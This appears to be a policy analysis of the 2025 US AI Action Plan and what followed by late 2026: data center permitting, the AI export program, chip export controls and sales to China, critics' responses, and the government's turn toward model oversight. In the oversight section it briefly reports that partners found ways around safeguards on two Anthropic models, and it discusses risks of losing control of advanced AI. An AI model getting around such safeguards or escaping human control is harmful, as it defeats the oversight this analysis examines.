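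Ball's interviewer, who works at IFP, added the institute's answer in a note. IFP agrees that there is plenty of private land, but it values federal sites because a single authority can handle approval, permits and siting there, and can use national security powers to speed up construction. This answers Ball's point about scarcity well but not his worry about leases, since the authority that can approve a project quickly can also impose conditions on it. The Energy Department still used a version of Fist's idea in September 2025, when it invited proposals for data centers at the Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan.

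### The grid

The White House proposed three steps for the power grid. The government should stabilize the existing grid by keeping power plants from closing too early and by using backup generators when demand peaks. It should get more out of the grid with better management software, upgraded lines and arrangements for large customers to use less power at critical times. And it should expand the grid, giving priority to "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on as needed, and to newer ones such as advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion.

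The section on the electric grid is one of the vaguest parts of the plan. Elsewhere, the White House usually assigned each recommendation to a named agency, but it named none for the grid. That may be because the federal government has limited control over the grid. Private utilities own much of it, regional operators run the wholesale markets, and state commissions decide much of what utilities may build and charge.

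### Results on construction by late 2026

Kratsios told CSIS that he would judge success by how long it takes to get from a first application to approval and "shovels in the ground". Any improvement on that measure is hard to credit to the plan yet, because the best-known federal steps began before it.

The Energy Department named four sites for data centers on 24 July 2025, the day after the plan's launch: the Idaho laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. But it had been considering 16 possible sites since April, when Biden's order was still in force. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, ordered PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write clearer rules for connecting data centers beside power plants. That case began in February 2025, before the plan. Energy Secretary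 Chris Wright's request for national rules on connecting large electricity users came after the plan, in October 2025, and fits its aims, though such rules would not themselves add generating capacity.

The orders also have limited reach. A company that builds on private land without federal money or a federal permit needs no NEPA study, so an exclusion saves it no time. It still needs local permission and a utility connection. Ball predicted in 2025 that hostility to AI would mostly take the form of local opposition to data centers, and by July 2026 Sacks was complaining about bans on them. Order 14318 gives no agency the power to override such bans.

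### Lessons from Huawei

The export strategy grew out of a failure Kratsios experienced during Trump's first term. He told CSIS that he spent "far too much time" trying to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from their networks. He believed the West had better technology, but many governments still wouldn't buy it because the United States could not put together a complete and affordable offer.

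He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because governments will feed tax files and health records into the models that run their public services, and he did not want those models to come from an adversary. He also argued that many governments want AI without knowing exactly what to buy. An American company can make cloud providers compete for its business and then choose a model and applications, but a technology minister may prefer to buy everything at once.

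In an interview, Gregory Allen asked Kratsios why American companies needed help when foreign customers were already eager to buy. Kratsios replied that the program would offer financing as well as convenience. The federal development banks knew how to finance ports and aircraft, and he wanted them to learn to finance chips and software. That is a reasonable case for helping poorer countries, but a much weaker one for helping the rich Gulf states that were already buying American chips in bulk.

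### Order 14320 and the 33 packages

Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program. Groups of companies led by industry may propose a full-stack export package, which must contain five layers:

- hardware, including chips, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labeling data
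- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The companies must also identify target countries or regions, explain who will build, own, and run the data centers, list the federal help they want, and comply with export controls. They must disclose how much of the hardware comes from American factories, but there is no minimum.

The commerce secretary chooses the packages after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of OSTP. A group of agencies chaired by the secretary of state then coordinates the finance, which can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies. Chosen packages get priority for these existing forms of support, and the order creates no new fund. Sacks's office has no role in this order or in Order 14318.

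Commerce called for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order. It excluded Chinese companies and technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Applicants did not need a foreign buyer. Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that it wanted a "menu" of standing offers that American officials could take to other governments.

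Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for the work.

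The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. They get faster reviews of export licenses, help from American diplomats and priority referrals for federal finance, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. A referral does not guarantee a loan, and groups that applied without a buyer still have to find one, so the list shows interest among sellers but does not yet show any exports.

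Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the government might just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Their worry looks justified because Salesforce, a business software company and one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Federal backing would achieve more if it went to sales that private lenders had refused to finance.

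Commerce was also due to open a new phase on 30 November in which companies can seek support for a single deal, no longer having to sell every layer together. This should suit buyers who already know what they want, but it gives up some of the simplicity that Kratsios was trying to offer.

Large chip sales continue through direct agreements between governments. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centers run by American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) presents this as a follow-up to a deal Trump made in May 2025, before the plan or the export program existed.

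### Export controls in the plan

The White House wanted to sell AI to allies while keeping the most useful technology from China. The plan's three main proposals on export controls deal with smuggled chips, chipmaking equipment and allies.

To counter smuggling, the plan recommends that agencies explore using features in advanced chips to verify which country the chips are in. Ball told Statecraft that "explore" was meant sincerely, because he did not know whether this was feasible or would make the chips less secure. He was more confident about having intelligence agencies share information with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls.

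Kratsios thought people worried too much about smuggling, because AI chips sit in racks that weigh tons and inspectors can count them. But Allen had just reminded him of a *Financial Times* report that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally that year. Kratsios was more concerned about Chinese companies renting foreign data centers to train large models. He wanted operators to check who their customers were and watch for very large training runs.

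The United States and its allies already restrict sales of major chipmaking machines to China, but they do not restrict many of the parts inside them. The plan recommends new controls on those parts. Kratsios pointed out that American parts in a foreign machine can also give Washington a legal basis for controlling the whole machine.

Export controls achieve little if another country sells China what American companies cannot. If allies do not follow American controls, the White House proposed using the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign goods made with American technology, and "secondary tariffs" on countries that keep supplying the targeted country. This is in tension with the export program, since the government would be threatening some of the countries it hoped to win as customers.

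The biggest recent change concerns the rented computing that Kratsios worried about. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scheduled for publication on 19 November, requires a license to export advanced chips to any overseas data center that supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

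The rule carries out the plan's general aim of stronger enforcement, although the plan does not mention remote access. Its timing may have more to do with events at Nvidia than with the plan. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that the rule came during a scandal at the company in which Jensen Huang stepped down.

### Does selling chips to China contradict the plan?

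Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of its leading chips, to comply with limits that Biden set in 2023. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July, about a week before the plan came out. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut for the government. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

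Sacks defended the H20 decision by arguing that the United States should not hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the revenue to compete with American companies elsewhere. Huang made a similar case. Ball summarized the strategy as keeping China dependent on American chips so that it does not build an industry that floods the world market. He found this "very reasonable" if the government also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. IFP thought that even H20 sales carried significant risk.

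The argument relies on Chinese buyers staying dependent on American chips, but they can use those chips while their own industry catches up. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to make its own chips. If so, the sales could do little to hold Huawei back.

There is also a dispute about whether the sales reduce the supply of chips for American buyers. Kratsios said in July 2025 that the big American cloud companies had all the chips they needed. Ball said a few weeks later that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, and that the limit was how many its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, could produce. If Ball was right, each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies.

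Kratsios told CSIS that H20 sales were not a "free-for-all", because each needed a license, and that the "highest-end" chips had to stay out of China. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip by December 2025, but it was far better than the H20, so whether the H200 decision broke his promise depends on what "highest-end" means.

The plan is less specific than he was. Ball pointed out that it sets no level of control and recommends only that the government enforce whatever controls it has. So the sales do not violate any of its recommendations, but they are much harder to reconcile with its reasoning. The White House wrote that denying adversaries access to advanced computing was a matter of "national security", which is an argument against selling China powerful chips legally as well as against letting them be smuggled.

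Ball wanted the government to state publicly how powerful the chips sold to China could be and how many China could buy. A Commerce rule of January 2026 partly did this by capping chip performance and limiting shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers. The disagreement then moved to individual licenses. In November, House Republicans released data on the AI chip shipments that Commerce had approved for China, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the approvals raised doubts about the department's security reviews (Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026)).

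## How was the plan judged outside government, and were the critics right?

Dean Ball told Statecraft that he had expected some critics to find the Action Plan too concerned with AI's risks, others to find it not nearly concerned enough, and newspapers to call it reckless, mostly because it came from Trump. Consumer, labor and environmental groups did condemn it. But technology companies and free-market think tanks liked it, and so did many people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

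Some critics misdescribed the plan, which includes a fair amount on AI risk. Other criticisms look stronger now than they did in July 2025. The plan puts no duties on AI developers, and when new models alarmed officials in 2026, the government had to improvise.

### Industry and the think tanks

Lisa Su of AMD explained her praise for the plan in Fox Business' *Tech titan says Trump administration 'really proactive' on keeping American AI leadership*, saying the administration had "really worked with us jointly" on keeping American AI technology in the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its dangers, reports in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that Elon Musk's company xAI welcomed a step toward removing regulatory barriers.

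Anthropic also welcomed the plan, but with more reservations. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its March submission to OSTP. It wanted the government to require leading developers to report publicly on how they test their models and manage catastrophic risks, which the plan does not propose. It objected to selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China and still opposed blocking state AI laws if the federal government failed to act.

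Free-market groups liked the plan because it mostly left companies alone. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praises a "wise policy course" in the spirit of "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be free to try things without asking permission. R Street thought the provision on "ideological bias" was unnecessary regulation. It also wanted Congress to pass laws, warning that a later president could easily undo the administration's work. The Foundation for American Innovation, another pro-technology think tank, called the plan "a giant leap in the right direction" in *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025).

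Others liked the contents but doubted that agencies would carry them out. *Trump's AI Action Plan*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, grades the plan "would be real nice if it happens" and criticizes it for omitting immigration, though American AI companies depend heavily on immigrants. Mowshowitz made the same complaint and added that the energy section leaves out solar and wind power. He guessed that the drafters lacked the influence to change the administration's position on either subject, which is plausible given how little power OSTP has.

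China released its own AI governance plan in the same week and called for international cooperation. *The Week in AI Governance* describes it as a general outline, with few of the specific actions found in the American plan. The comparison is a little unfair, because China was addressing other governments, while the White House was mostly telling its own agencies what to do. The Action Plan makes just one recommendation on international bodies, which is to use them to argue for rules that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

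### The People's AI Action Plan

The best-organized opposition came from more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups, which launched a "People's AI Action Plan" on 22 July 2025, the day before the White House published its plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, announced the launch. Its directors, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House's plan to promote AI that is "used on us, not by us". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the administration's policy "a billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech". The head of a nurses' union objected to companies using patients as "guinea pigs".

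These groups judged the administration on its record and on the industry's lobbying. Their alternative was also much less specific than the plan they opposed. It set goals such as good jobs and clean energy, but left the measures for achieving them to the member groups' separate work.

Few people changed their minds after reading the plan. EPIC, which belonged to the coalition, called it "yet another gift to Big Tech" in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*. In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America saw "deregulation at all costs" and objected to putting "dirty data centers" on federal land. Demand Progress's *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025) treats the clause on state funding as a revival of the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected.

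Industry clearly influenced the plan, as Anthropic's statement shows, but the charge that industry wrote it is too strong. Ball described drafting it himself, and Anthropic did not get the reporting rules it had asked for.

The warnings about state laws have proved more accurate. West told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, that agencies might withhold money unrelated to AI, and that Congress might take up the moratorium again in the fall. She was wrong about the plan's text, which covers only AI-related funding, but she correctly anticipated what the administration would do. Trump's December order extended to unrelated grants, and his allies went back to Congress about the moratorium that autumn.

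Environmental critics objected mainly to data centers. Friends of the Earth, the Center for Biological Diversity and Memphis Community Against Pollution joined the coalition. The Memphis group's director said data centers were speeding up environmental damage in places that had already suffered from it. In Hendrix's interview, Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition said a data center can use as much electricity as a city and employ perhaps 20 people once construction ends. Gerety did not think local officials were foolish to want one, since many badly need the tax revenue, but feared the plan would weaken their bargaining position. Maia Woluchem of the research institute Data & Society worried that faster approvals would leave town and county officials to deal with the consequences.

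Gerety went too far in predicting that companies would build with "no state oversight". Trump's permitting order did not take away state and local powers, including the power to ban data centers.

### Does the plan neglect AI risk?

*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes AI safety groups' expectations as "rock bottom" and reports that nearly everyone its writer spoke to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called the plan "cautiously promising". Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that the safety community "generally applauded" it. Mowshowitz thought the plan pleased both sides because people who worry about AI look mainly at the proposed actions, while many who don't worry care more about its defiant tone.

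There was something for the worried to applaud. The White House admits in the plan that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it recommends several kinds of work on AI risk:

- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems within limits) and robustness (making them hard to trick).
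- CAISI would test the most advanced models, in partnership with their developers, for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons.
- Agencies would add AI failures to their procedures for responding to cyber incidents, and a new center would share warnings about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure.
- Institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

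The DNA proposal is the firmest of these. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, so a malicious customer could try to order part of a dangerous virus. Screening compares each order with known threats and checks who is buying. The plan calls for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation", in which suppliers declare that they comply. The proposal would still not cover a private laboratory that takes no federal research money.

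The plan places no duty on AI developers. Transformer pointed out that companies were "still under no obligation" to evaluate their models, which limits the value of better tests. Mowshowitz asked how CAISI would get to test a model before its release and what the government would do if it found a problem, neither of which the plan specifies.

The plan also never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or the possibility that people could lose control of such a system. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, called this a "missed opportunity". *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from the conservative think tank AEI, also describes the plan as "conspicuously silent" on the subject. The White House justifies the interpretability research more narrowly, saying that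 the military cannot rely on systems it cannot predict. But the same research could help people keep control of AI whatever the motive for funding it, so the missing duties seem the more serious gap.

Since then, agencies have done more on testing than on DNA. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, lists CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also lists a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which CAISI carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute. All three models are Chinese, so the results provide little information about the risks of American ones. The audit found no public record of how agencies use the evaluations.

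The Wilson Center found no new enforcement on DNA synthesis by 27 August 2026. A 2024 framework that relies on attestation still applied to federally funded research. The center also did not find the system OSTP was supposed to arrange for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, though it acknowledged that some work may not be public. The charge of neglect describes the government's follow-through more accurately than the plan's text.

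### The turn toward federal oversight in 2026

According to accounts relayed by the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March 2026 that their new AI system was an "unstoppable weapon". Officials then considered a 90-day review, which Sacks opposed. In June Trump instead signed an order for a voluntary framework through which the government can get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In Fox's *David Sacks warns overregulation could cost us the AI race to China*, Sacks linked the 30-day review mainly to cyber risks and warned against going further.

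The Commerce Department went much further that month. On 12 June it used export controls to make Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Anthropic's partners had reported ways to get around the safeguards. The department lifted the restriction less than three weeks later.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as "volatile" and damaging to safety efforts worldwide. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the embargo hurt the administration's own export drive. Many governments already wanted AI that did not depend on the United States, and the embargo showed them the risk of that dependence.

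The plan had aimed export controls at adversaries. In June the government used them against an American company, and the ban also covered citizens of allied countries. It probably did so because it had no better tool, since the plan had not proposed a power to hold back a dangerous model and Congress had not created one. Anthropic might have found clear rules easier to live with than a sudden order. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the new arrangements a licensing system in practice, although Trump's June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

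Sacks continued to argue against government approval of models. He had already accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses (headline of Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). In September Amodei called for companies to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked without forming a "cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, the threat of lawsuits over unsafe products, to keep them careful.

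Sacks also told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". He suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the latest calls for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He had not always sounded so relaxed, and Harlan Stewart, a critic of the plan in 2025, cited Sacks's description of AI as a "potential successor species".

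Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring any official to understand the technology. But courts act after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company can pay. Sacks's position is also in some tension with the Action Plan's review of FTC cases, although the review concerned the agency's own theories of liability, not private lawsuits.

Sacks told Bloomberg that he supported standards for transparency and audits as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to the Chinese report *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网科技, 2026). This was close to what Anthropic had wanted in July 2025.

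On 29 September Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes investors and founders in San Francisco as "ebullient" about the White House's hands-off approach. Developers take on more under the accord than they did under the plan, but they would not break the law by failing to comply.

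### Sacks's investments

Critics also accuse Sacks of making policy that helped his own investments. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as an investor with extensive AI and crypto holdings who steered AI policy "to the benefit of industry".

Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one waiver for crypto and another for AI. Such a waiver means that the government considers the official's remaining interest too small to be likely to affect his work, not that he has no conflict.

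In an investigation published on 30 November 2025, the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that his podcast, *All-In*, had asked sponsors of the July launch for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. According to the *Times*, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, intervened to stop the podcast from being the only host.

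Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false, saying he had followed the ethics rules and government service had cost him money. Separately, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats had written to him in September 2025 to ask whether he had exceeded his 130-day limit.

The waivers are documented, and the number of investments comes from the *Times*'s analysis of Sacks's disclosures. A policy that helps the whole AI industry will tend to help someone who owns hundreds of AI investments, so the potential conflict was real even if he acted in good faith. The claim that he shaped the Action Plan for his own profit is still an allegation, since nobody has shown which passages he changed or why.

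### The one-year audit

The Wilson Center checked the whole plan, recommendation by recommendation, as of 27 August 2026. It counted 103 recommendations and sorted them by what it could confirm from public sources:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The audit's evidence of progress consists mostly of administrative steps, such as guidance, requests for information, calls for funding proposals, new task forces and the selection of sites. "Completed" means that an agency has publicly produced what the recommendation called for, whether or not the result worked. For example, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has set up tools to help agencies buy AI. But federal auditors found that it and three other agencies were not systematically collecting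 lessons from their AI purchases.

The plan's proposals on computing power are "partly implemented", but progress on them has been uneven. The National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the agency that runs it. The government has not created the proposed market in computing power.

This method favors recommendations that an agency can satisfy by publishing something, as the Wilson Center acknowledges. It also provides only weak evidence that the plan caused the progress described. The audit's account of progress includes Trump's December order on state laws, which went well beyond the plan, and the search for federal data center sites, which began before it. The 33 unverifiable recommendations are not necessarily failures, because some concern intelligence and defense work that agencies would not publicize.

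For its next review, the Wilson Center wants evidence of results, such as workers trained, permit waits shortened and export deals financed. It also suggests that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations.
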